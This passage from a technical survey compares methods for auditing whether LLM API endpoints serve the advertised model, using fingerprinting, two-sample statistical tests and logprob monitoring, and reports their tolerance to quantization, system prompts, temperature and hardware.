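These experiments did not vary the GPU, inference engine or numerical precision, so the argument that LLMmap tolerates hardware differences is based on how it works. Rounding rarely changes a refusal. In other replies, it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but the result is often a rewording, such as "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", which should barely change the embedding. The network has also learned to recognise the same model under different system prompts, which usually change a reply more than rounding does.

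The same properties make quantization hard to detect. An 8-bit copy will usually refuse the same requests in the same style as the original, and the network has learned to ignore occasional changes of wording. The list of names also has no entry for a quantized copy, so LLMmap could not report one even if the network detected the difference.

A second version of LLMmap lets users add models to its library without retraining its network. The network outputs a signature of 384 numbers, and the method names the model in the library with the most similar signature. Accuracy was 91% for models that the network had seen in training and 81% for models added afterwards.

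Results on other models have been worse. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the released network to look for the parent model of each of 22 suspect checkpoints (saved sets of weights). The network ranked the right parent first for only five and in the top three for 11. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added 16 commercial endpoints to the library, and LLMmap then matched five of them to the wrong model even though nothing had changed.

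LLMmap was also tested on five models under six configurations. With no added system prompt and a temperature of zero, it misidentified three of the five honest endpoints. With role prompts, retrieved text and temperatures up to 0.7, it misidentified three or four of the five each time. The changes in configuration therefore explain few of the errors. A more likely cause is that its network, trained on models from 2024, does not separate current ones well.

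### Favourite random numbers

When asked to choose at random, language models give some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used these differences to fingerprint 165 models on OpenRouter. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was asked for a random number between 1 and 100, while the most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3. The full test has ten such questions, about numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner collected 30 one-word answers to each of the 40 prompts (15 from the most expensive models) at a temperature of 1.0, at a total cost of $34.44.

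To compare two endpoints, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each prompt and averages the results. For answer distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one endpoint always answers 42 and another answers 42 and 47 equally often, their divergence is 0.31.

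An endpoint passes if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. To measure the error rate, Bruckner split each model's answers into halves and compared halves from the same model with halves from different models. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, 7.3% of same-model pairs failed and 7.3% of different-model pairs passed. Using only eight of the 40 prompts, which takes about 120 one-word answers, raised both rates to 10.6%.

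Changing the provider made the test less reliable. For 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Only some of these ten differed more than two distinct models typically do, although Bruckner describes all ten that way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from Cloudflare and from Parasail were 0.716 apart, but GPT-4 from Azure and from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, less than the median for different models. Bruckner does not know whether any of the ten involved a substitution, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

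A different GPU alone is unlikely to cause distances of this size. The median shift between GPUs in Cooper and colleagues' experiments was 0.063 nats, which would move an answer's probability from 50% to 51.6%. With 30 answers, chance typically moves that answer's observed share by about nine percentage points. Quantization, a different chat template or a hidden system prompt is a more likely explanation.

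Bruckner tested none of these separately. Every request used the same system prompt, and Bruckner left reworded questions to future work. A few answers were collected at temperature zero, but they show only how often answers repeat. With a single provider, 90.4% of prompts always got the same answer, compared with 84.5% when Bruckner pooled the providers. Bruckner did not test an endpoint running at a different temperature from its reference, and excluded models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off.

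*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses random choices for a stricter test, because a regulator may want to know whether an endpoint still has the exact configuration that passed an audit. It therefore treats each combination of weights, precision, system prompt and decoding settings as a separate *instance*.

Each FLIPS query asks for a random sequence of 500 symbols drawn from two tokens, such as "car" and "sun". FLIPS converts the reply to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics. Thirty-one come from a test suite that the US standards institute NIST designed for random-number generators. The others include the sequence's length, how often it switches symbol and how it begins. A classifier made of decision trees uses these statistics to estimate the probability that the reply came from each known instance. FLIPS combines the results of 32 replies to choose the model,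 then uses a second classifier to choose among that model's instances.

The method works because the model, rather than random sampling, determines most of the tokens. For most token pairs, the two tokens' probabilities were within a factor of two at fewer than a quarter of positions. The rest of the sequence mainly reflects the model's tendencies, which depend on its settings.

Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 instances of 25 open-weight models. It identified the exact instance 76.6% of the time with 32 queries and 60.1% with eight. LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, never exceeded 33.4%. An earlier version of the paper reported 96.2% for FLIPS with eight queries, but an error had leaked the correct labels into the test data. The original method scored 24.6% without the leak, and the researchers then redesigned it.

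FLIPS identified some settings more reliably than others. It recognized 97.7% of samples generated at a temperature of 0.4 but 71.5% of those at 1.0. It did worst on two system prompts that differ only in whether they describe the user as conservative or liberal, with 57.3% and 55.0% correct. In quantization tests, which covered only four models, it recognized 86.6% of samples from 4-bit copies and 60.7% from 8-bit copies at a temperature of 1.0.

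All the instances ran on A100s with the vLLM engine. A check with 32 queries uses up to 16,000 symbols, far more evidence than 30 one-word answers, and can detect many 8-bit copies. A check this sensitive might also react to a new GPU or attention backend, so a legitimate hardware upgrade could look like a different instance.

### Models missing from the list

A *closed-set* classifier can only return models on its list, so if the true model is missing, it returns the nearest entry. For example, NVIDIA built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's survey its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, which Bruckner attributes to heavy further training. A nearest-neighbour classifier would label it a Qwen model. Across the survey, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

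An unfamiliar configuration of a listed model can cause the same mistake. Suppose a provider serves the genuine Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a system prompt unlike any in LLMmap's training data. If the prompt makes the replies slightly more like Smaug's than like Llama's usual replies, LLMmap will name Smaug, and the auditor may wrongly accuse the provider of substitution.

An *open-set* method can also label an endpoint as unknown. Pasquini and colleagues added a classifier that correctly separated known from unknown models about 82% of the time. The task is harder when every configuration counts as a separate entry. Richardeau and colleagues withheld 23 of their 237 instances from training and tested whether FLIPS would flag them as new. With 32 queries, it flagged 41.1% of the samples from withheld instances, but only 22.9% of its flags were correct. Withheld instances supplied about 9.6%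 of the samples, so these figures imply that FLIPS also flagged roughly 15% of the samples from familiar instances.

Withheld instances are hard to spot because most are very similar to one on the list. For 90.9% of samples from withheld instances, FLIPS's top prediction was wrong in only one attribute, such as the system prompt or the precision. When the researchers also removed the similar instances, the AUC for spotting new instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. These errors hardly matter to someone who only wants to identify the underlying model, which FLIPS got wrong only about 1% as often as random guessing would in the closed-set test. An error in precision is serious, however, because a provider honestly serving the full-precision model could be reported as serving a 4-bit copy.

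### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

An auditor who only needs to check an advertised name can avoid this forced choice by comparing the endpoint with a single reference. Fang and colleagues do this in their method, KBF, by asking about obscure facts. Common facts don't separate models because most models know them, and a model asked about something too obscure gives a different guess each time. KBF therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly, and other models often answer differently. Four test models repeated their own recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

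The reference model generates candidate facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor asks about each one three times, once at temperature zero and twice at 0.7, and keeps the questions with consistent answers. By default, the auditor also drops questions that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same way. One remaining question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 gives as 126 °C. Any answer within three degrees of that counts as a match, whether or not it is correct.

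Because the reference sometimes contradicts itself, the auditor questions it again and counts the mismatches. This count gives an upper limit $p_0$ on the reference's true mismatch rate, with 99% confidence. If an endpoint gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ answers, KBF flags it when

$$\Pr(X\ge k)<0.05,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p_0)$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, contradicted itself on about three of its 224 questions (1.3%). This puts $p_0$ at about 4.4%, so KBF would flag an endpoint with 16 or more mismatches (about 7%). The margin leaves room for ordinary rounding differences. An answer that changes from 126 to 127 still counts as a match, and rounding is less likely to change short answers.

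Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 155 substitutions among 16 commercial endpoints, in which a cheaper or similarly priced model replaced the advertised one, and it caught them all. It raised no false alarms in 16 retests of unchanged endpoints, or in 28 more with new questions in September 2026, though zero false alarms in 44 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%. KBF is weaker when a more expensive model replaces a cheaper one, because the stronger model knows many of the same facts. It missed 13 of 85 of these cases. If a reseller diverts only some requests, KBF catches 95% of simulated cases with two rounds of questions once the diverted share reaches 15% to 55%, depending on the models.

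Of the methods covered here, KBF has the broadest tests of honest variation:

- **System prompt and temperature:** Under the six configurations that Fang and colleagues also used for LLMmap, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials. With other role prompts, reasoning instructions and retrieved text, it raised two in 80, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, which often contradicts itself. Harsher settings caused two false alarms in 15 trials. In one, the system prompt told Kimi-K2 to give approximate answers. In the other, GPT-4.1-nano ran at a temperature of 1.0.
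- **Precision:** KBF accepted all nine endpoints that served 8-bit or 4-bit versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A more sensitive test, which checks whether the same individual questions still match, distinguished four of the nine from the full-precision reference.
- **Provider:** KBF accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6 through all five provider routes tested. IRIS, another method based on random choices, rejected one of them.
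- **Time:** All 16 models still matched their original answers after seven weeks. After about six months, ten of 11 did, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

Given the precision result, KBF is a poor test for anyone who regards undisclosed 4-bit weights as a substitution. KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints sold by six resellers, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would require independent evidence.

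### Choosing between equivalent tools

Many applications let a model call outside tools, such as a calendar or an email service, and some return only the tool call, without any text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by its preferences among equivalent tools. One of the 20 test requests is "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm", which comes with four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. *AgentProv* sends each request 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records how often the model picks each one.

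The test statistic $T$ is the sum of squared differences between the choice frequencies of the endpoint and the reference. To set the threshold, the auditor pools the choices from both, randomly reassigns them to the two groups and recalculates $T$, repeating this 1,000 times. If the observed $T$ is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, AgentProv rejects the endpoint.

The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models among 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it matched each of the 36 with itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another. Replacing the tool names with random strings did not change its decisions on a set of 12 models.

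System prompts matter because providers often add text that customers can't see. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported prompt lengths different from those the official chat templates should produce. In a controlled test, they gave five unchanged models an empty, a short and a long system prompt. AgentProv raised one false alarm in the 15 trials, a version of LLMmap that earlier auditors had used to check resellers raised three, and Gao and colleagues' comparison of whole replies raised ten. A safety policy caused no false alarms for AgentProv in six trials, but instructions from an agent framework caused two in six, so some prompts change which tools a model tends to choose.

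AgentProv accepted 8-bit copies of both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but at four bits it accepted only the Qwen copy. When Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenRouter endpoints with local copies of the same models, AgentProv accepted seven. Of the two it rejected, Llama-3.2-3B had 25 unexplained extra tokens in its prompt and Mistral-Nemo had none. AgentProv also accepted all nine OpenAI models resold by OpenRouter. Every query used a temperature of 0.7, so its response to a provider that overrides the requested temperature is unknown.

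### Variations the tests did not isolate

| Method | Precision | Provider | Temperature | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Not varied | Not varied | 0 to 1 | 60 prompts |
| *One Token Is Enough* | Not isolated | 34 pairs | 1.0; repeatability only at 0 | One fixed prompt |
| FLIPS | 8-bit and 4-bit, as separate instances | Not varied | 0.4 to 1.0, as separate instances | Four, as separate instances |
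| KBF | Nine 8-bit or 4-bit endpoints | Five routes for one model | 0 to 1.0 | Many role prompts and wrappers |
| AgentProv | 8-bit and 4-bit copies of two models | 18 endpoints | 0.7 only | Five prompts |

None of the original experiments in the table changed the GPU, attention backend, inference engine or batch size on its own. The provider comparisons probably included such changes, but precision, chat templates and hidden prompts may have differed too. A method that accepts the same model from several providers has tolerated whatever differed between them. A rejection could come from any of these differences or from a provider substituting another model.

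## Testing whether two services give the same distribution of replies

KBF and AgentProv compare an endpoint with a single reference, but only through short answers to specially chosen questions. A *two-sample test* makes the same kind of comparison with ordinary text. It estimates how often two sets of replies from a single distribution would differ by chance as much as the endpoint's and the reference's do. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that

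$$P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$$

for every reply and every prompt in the test. Because the hypothesis covers the whole distribution, a provider can violate it by changing the temperature as well as by changing the model. Taken literally, it also leaves no room for a different GPU.

### From replies to a test statistic

The simplest test would count how often each reply appears in the two sets. This doesn't work for long text, because sampled replies rarely repeat. When Gao and colleagues tried a test that counted only identical replies, it had almost no power on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. Their method, Model Equality Testing, counts partial matches instead. It measures the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which they have the same token:

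$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

This is called a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. The test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

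Here $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are two replies from the reference, and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are two from the endpoint. If both sources have the same distribution, the expected value is zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word and the kernel counts the positions where two replies have the same letter. The reference replies "cat", "cat", "cat" and "car", and the endpoint replies "cot", "cot", "cot" and "dot". Two reference replies share 2.5 letters on average, as do two endpoint replies. A reference reply and an endpoint reply share 1.5 on average, so the MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

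To find out whether an MMD of 2 is unusually large, the auditor can pool the eight words and divide them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 divisions, 36 give −0.33 and 32 give 0.25. The other two, which are the original division and the same one with the groups swapped, give 2. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the endpoint. With more replies there are too many divisions to list, so the auditor shuffles the replies at random, as in AgentProv. An auditor who can collect plenty of reference replies can instead repeatedly draw both sets from the reference and see how large the MMD gets.

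In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected ten replies to each from both sources, at a temperature of 1. They compared only replies to the same prompt and averaged the results.

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it cannot distinguish an endpoint that replies "at" or "in" equally often from one that replies "an" or "it" equally often. It also depends on alignment, because one missing character at the start of a reply shifts everything after it and removes most of the matches.

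An auditor who holds the weights can avoid the alignment problem by scoring each reply with the reference model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 different prompts to the endpoint and collect one reply to each. They also generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score each reply by finding where each token ranks in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then averaging the logarithms of these ranks. A reply of only first-choice tokens scores zero, and replies with lower-ranked tokens score higher.

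The method then converts the endpoint's score into a percentile among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt. A reply that scores higher than 83 of them has a percentile of 0.83, and a random number breaks any ties. If the endpoint serves the reference model in the same way, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it often picks tokens that the reference considers unlikely, too many of them will be near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. For $n$ percentiles sorted as $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$, its statistic is

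$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues flag the endpoint when this value would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They take their test prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and send each one to the endpoint only once. This makes the audit harder for a provider to recognize than one that repeats the same 25 prompts across 250 requests.

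### Which changes the tests detect

Gao and colleagues measured the power of Model Equality Testing at a 5% false-alarm rate by comparing each model's full-precision (FP32) version with altered copies.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermarked output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
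| Mistral-7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |
| Phi-3-mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the test detected 8-bit weights only slightly more often than it raised false alarms. Detection also depends on the prompts, so an endpoint that passes the test with one set could fail it with another. For Llama-3-8B, the test detected 8-bit weights 11% of the time with English passages and 100% of the time with French ones.

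Other changes were easier to detect. Power was at least 97% when the temperature was 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Fine-tuning for only 42 steps raised power above 50%. FP16 was much harder to distinguish from FP32 than the quantized versions were.

Commercial endpoints usually return text without showing how it divides into tokens, so an auditor has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. With ten replies per prompt, the power to distinguish Llama-3-8B from a quantized version fell to 38% for 4-bit weights and 30% for 8-bit weights. Collecting 50 replies per prompt raised both figures to at least 96%. Even with ten replies, the character-based test always detected a switch between model families, and its power to distinguish different Llama models ranged from 53% to 100%.

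Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The services may have changed since. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3-8B endpoint was about as far from the genuine weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies were also less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain. But Perplexity's Llama-3.1-8B endpoint solved only 6% of the coding problems, compared with 67% for the reference, so temperature probably isn't the whole explanation.

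A failed test does not always mean that the service is worse. The Fireworks endpoint that failed also served Llama-3.1-8B, and it solved 68% of the same problems.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 replies from the endpoint. They also simulated providers that serve the altered model for only some requests, and averaged each test's statistical power over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that could not detect the change would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

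| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit weights, but neither method reliably detected 8-bit weights. With mathematics prompts, the rank-based test's score for 8-bit Llama rose to 0.253, while the scores for 8-bit Mistral and Gemma stayed below 0.07. Hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with scores between 0.858 and 0.895.

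Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several kinds of audit and found that most had trouble detecting quantization. They trained classifiers to distinguish an original model from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 replies from each. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% when using the same approach to distinguish different models. Asking a model about itself sometimes revealed its name, but questions about its size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores were also too close to be much help, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8%.

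Cai and colleagues also studied providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Model Equality Testing could detect the 8-bit versions of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models when they served every request. When they served only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For the smaller models tested, power stayed below 20% even when the substitute served every request.

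Exact comparisons were too sensitive. Cai and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, replies from several APIs never exactly matched those they generated locally with the same models. Logprobs gave a stronger signal than text, but they also varied between inference engines and between A100 and H100 GPUs.

### How many queries an audit needs

If a provider diverts only a tenth of its requests to another model, most replies contain no evidence of it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method for calculating in advance how many queries an auditor needs in such cases. The auditor asks for short random strings, such as 16 binary digits, and trains a classifier on replies from the reference and from possible substitutes. A reply counts as a *tell* if the classifier rates it sufficiently unlike the reference's.

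Suppose the provider diverts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests and a fraction $q$ of the substitute's replies are tells. Each query then has a probability of at least $\varepsilon q$ of producing one. The probability of seeing none in $m$ queries is at most $(1-\varepsilon q)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon qm}$. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below $\delta$, the auditor needs

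$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

queries. For a 5% chance of a miss, with 10% of requests diverted and tells in 30% of the substitute's replies, this gives $\ln(20)/(0.1\times0.3)=2.996/0.03$, or about 100 queries. If the provider diverted only 5% of requests, the auditor would need 200.

The formula applies when the auditor flags the endpoint after a single tell, which is safe only if the reference almost never produces one. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over 100 queries, at most one honest reply in 2,000 can be a tell. Confirming this would take about 6,000 reference replies without a tell. IRIS's standard test for diverted traffic therefore counts the tells and compares the total with the number expected from an honest endpoint. This is more practical, but the number of queries then grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

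Zhang and colleagues tested this version on simulated mixtures of replies from 17 commercial and open models, using 80 queries per audit. With 30% of requests diverted, its average power was 85% for the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough to test. Its false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but was 56% for one pair.

In the quantization experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and FP16 versions of Qwen3-0.6B. They found that 42% of the 4-bit model's replies were tells when they asked for 16 binary digits, but only 6% were when they asked for a number from 1 to 100. The 6% fell to zero when they removed the length and formatting of the reply from the classifier's data. Without those features, the share of tells for 16 digits rose with model size, from 35% at 0.6 billion parameters (in a new set of replies) to 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion. When they compared two separate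 FP16 runs of the smallest model as a control, at most 3% of replies were tells.

The control shows that IRIS doesn't mistake ordinary random sampling for quantization, but it doesn't justify flagging an endpoint after one tell. According to the formula, 72 queries are enough to detect an endpoint that uses 4-bit weights on 10% of requests. But if 3% of honest replies are tells, 72 honest replies will include at least one tell about 89% of the time. An auditor would therefore have to count tells, which would take more queries.

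Miao and Huang's group reduced the cost further in a test for API resellers that they published in October 2026. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a letter, number or color from a list. They send each one to the reseller 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers from a reference. A chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$ for each question. To combine the $J$ p-values, they calculate

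$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

This method, the Cauchy combination test, gives small p-values the most weight. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, the combined value is 0.005. The test can therefore detect a substitution even when only one of the five questions shows strong evidence of it.

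Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. In every case, the evidence of substitution was clearly stronger for the substitute than for the genuine model, even when both came from the same family. For the four models whose costs they analyzed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the reference answers cost up to another $0.96 per model, but the auditor can reuse them.

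The test is much less tolerant of changes in configuration. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and tried up to 26 changes to the system prompt, decoding settings and output limit. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at least 69% of audits. However, it frequently rejected the other three models after some minor changes. When the system prompt asked for lowercase answers, direct answers, evenly spread choices or JSON formatting, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time.

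The method can also identify the stored model, or mixture of two models, that best fits the reseller's answers. In simulations of full substitution, it identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time with ten answers per question. But it can only return substitutions as explanations, so, like a closed-set classifier, it could identify the wrong model when an honest reseller has added a system prompt. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that black-box replies alone cannot distinguish substitution from tools, retrieved text or other changes in the serving stack.

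### Which stack produced the reference

A two-sample test compares the endpoint with a model running on a particular stack, so its false-alarm rate applies only to endpoints running on a closely matching stack.

| Test | Source of the reference replies | Check with unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Four types of GPU, two inference libraries | Reference against itself: 4–7% flagged |
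| Rank-based test | vLLM on an A6000 | Same model on an A100: 6–9% flagged |
| IRIS | Local server with A40s, or endpoints on OpenRouter | Second FP16 run: tells in up to 3% of replies |
| October 2026 reseller test | Developers' own APIs; self-hosted for two open models | New answers from the same endpoint |

Only Zhu and colleagues report a check designed to compare GPUs. Their test flagged the A100 in 9.4% of trials for Llama, 5.8% for Mistral and 6.0% for Gemma. Model Equality Testing flagged it in 14.2%, 13.8% and 8.4%, respectively. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, so changing the GPU may have caused a few extra false alarms at this sample size.

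The difference between the two tests may come from how they combine prompts. A new GPU shifts the replies toward different tokens on different prompts, so some of the shifts cancel out when the rank-based test pools the percentiles from all the prompts. The MMD measures a squared distance for each prompt, so shifts in opposite directions still add up. Cancellation could also make 8-bit weights harder to detect with the rank-based test.

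Live services differed from the reference more than the A100 did. The rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita, but Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the rank-based test flagged 19% of trials, while Model Equality Testing flagged all of them. The service had left out the space at the beginning of each reply, and after the researchers restored it, Model Equality Testing flagged 21% of trials.

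Gao and colleagues matched their chat template to the providers' by comparing the number of tokens in each prompt. The standard Llama 3.1 template, which includes the current date, didn't match, but the older Llama 3 template did, so they used that. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date. An auditor who kept using reference replies from that summer would then have been comparing replies to two different prompts.

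A local copy can be a poor reference even for an honest service. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for eight-digit strings through OpenRouter and on their own server, which ran a quantized version with truncated sampling. The local copy gave 34 different strings in 120 replies, while the OpenRouter endpoint gave 97 in 100. A classifier distinguished single replies from the two sources with an AUC of 0.95. An auditor who treated the local copy as genuine would probably have accused the provider of substitution, even though the auditor's own copy was the quantized one.

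Using another provider as the reference doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of three open-weight models on OpenRouter and could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs that served the same model. The exception was a pair serving Llama-3.3-70B, one in BF16 and the other in FP16. Some providers that advertised the same 8-bit precision for Mistral-Nemo differed so much that a single reply was enough to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to kernels, but a hidden prompt, another template or different sampling settings seem more likely, because the difference is far larger than rounding usually causes.

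### Why exact equality is too strict

Collecting more replies reduces random error but does not remove a systematic difference. Suppose an honest endpoint differs from the reference by Cooper and colleagues' median shift between GPUs, so that the probability of "Yes" on one yes/no prompt is 51.6% instead of 50%. With $n$ replies from each side, the standard error of the difference between the two observed shares of "Yes" is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. This is 4.5 percentage points for 250 replies, which is too large to detect a 1.6-point difference reliably, but 0.3 points for 50,000 replies, which is small enough to detect it.

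| Replies from each side | Chance of flagging the honest endpoint |
|---|---|
| 250 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 35% |
| 16,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | Over 99% |

These figures are for a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The test is working correctly in every row, because the two distributions differ for this endpoint and the null hypothesis is therefore false. Any test that can detect the difference will reject the null hypothesis given enough samples.

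With some prompts, the test would flag an honest provider after far fewer replies. For the World Cup question, about 110 replies from each of the two stacks that differed most would be enough to do so 80% of the time. A shared random seed would remove most of the sampling noise, but it would also make these hardware differences easier to detect.

Small audits therefore tolerate different hardware mainly because they don't collect enough data to detect it. This tolerance is unreliable because an auditor who increases the sample to detect 8-bit weights also becomes more likely to flag an honest provider that uses a different GPU. Two auditors with different budgets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same endpoint.

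A better approach is to decide which differences are acceptable and include them in the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues took a first step in their 2024 audit by treating both the FP32 and FP16 versions of the model as acceptable. They tested the endpoint against each version at a false-alarm rate of 1% and flagged it only if both tests rejected it. If the endpoint matches one version, the test against that version rejects it at most 1% of the time, so the combined false-alarm rate is also at most 1%.

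On the coding problems, the FP32 version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 67% and the FP16 version solved 39%, so the two were not interchangeable. The gap between them was wider than the gap between the FP32 version and Amazon's endpoint, which solved 52% and failed the audit. Accepting both versions lowered the power to detect other changes and still did not explicitly account for engines or GPUs outside the reference pool. Accounting for those would require calibration over many more honest configurations.

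## Monitoring one service for change

A customer can also compare an endpoint's current output with its past output. This requires no trusted copy of the model, and both sets of output come from the same serving stack until the provider changes it.

Providers can change an endpoint at any time, so monitoring has to be cheap enough to run often. The public project DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues designed two much cheaper methods, which send very short prompts and read only the first token of each reply. Logprob tracking (2025) needs an endpoint that returns logprobs, while Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT, 2026) needs only the reply's text.

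### Averaging logprobs

Logprob tracking sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Identical requests often return different logprobs, because batches vary and successive requests may reach different GPUs. When Chauvin and colleagues sent this prompt to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. The method therefore treats each logprob as a random draw and tests whether the distribution has changed.

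The auditor collects $N$ replies in each of two periods. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two periods, and let $n$ be the number of different tokens listed in any reply. The test statistic is the average absolute difference:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Endpoints return logprobs for only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. The method then substitutes the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing token's logprob can't be higher. A permutation test, like the one in Model Equality Testing, gives the p-value.

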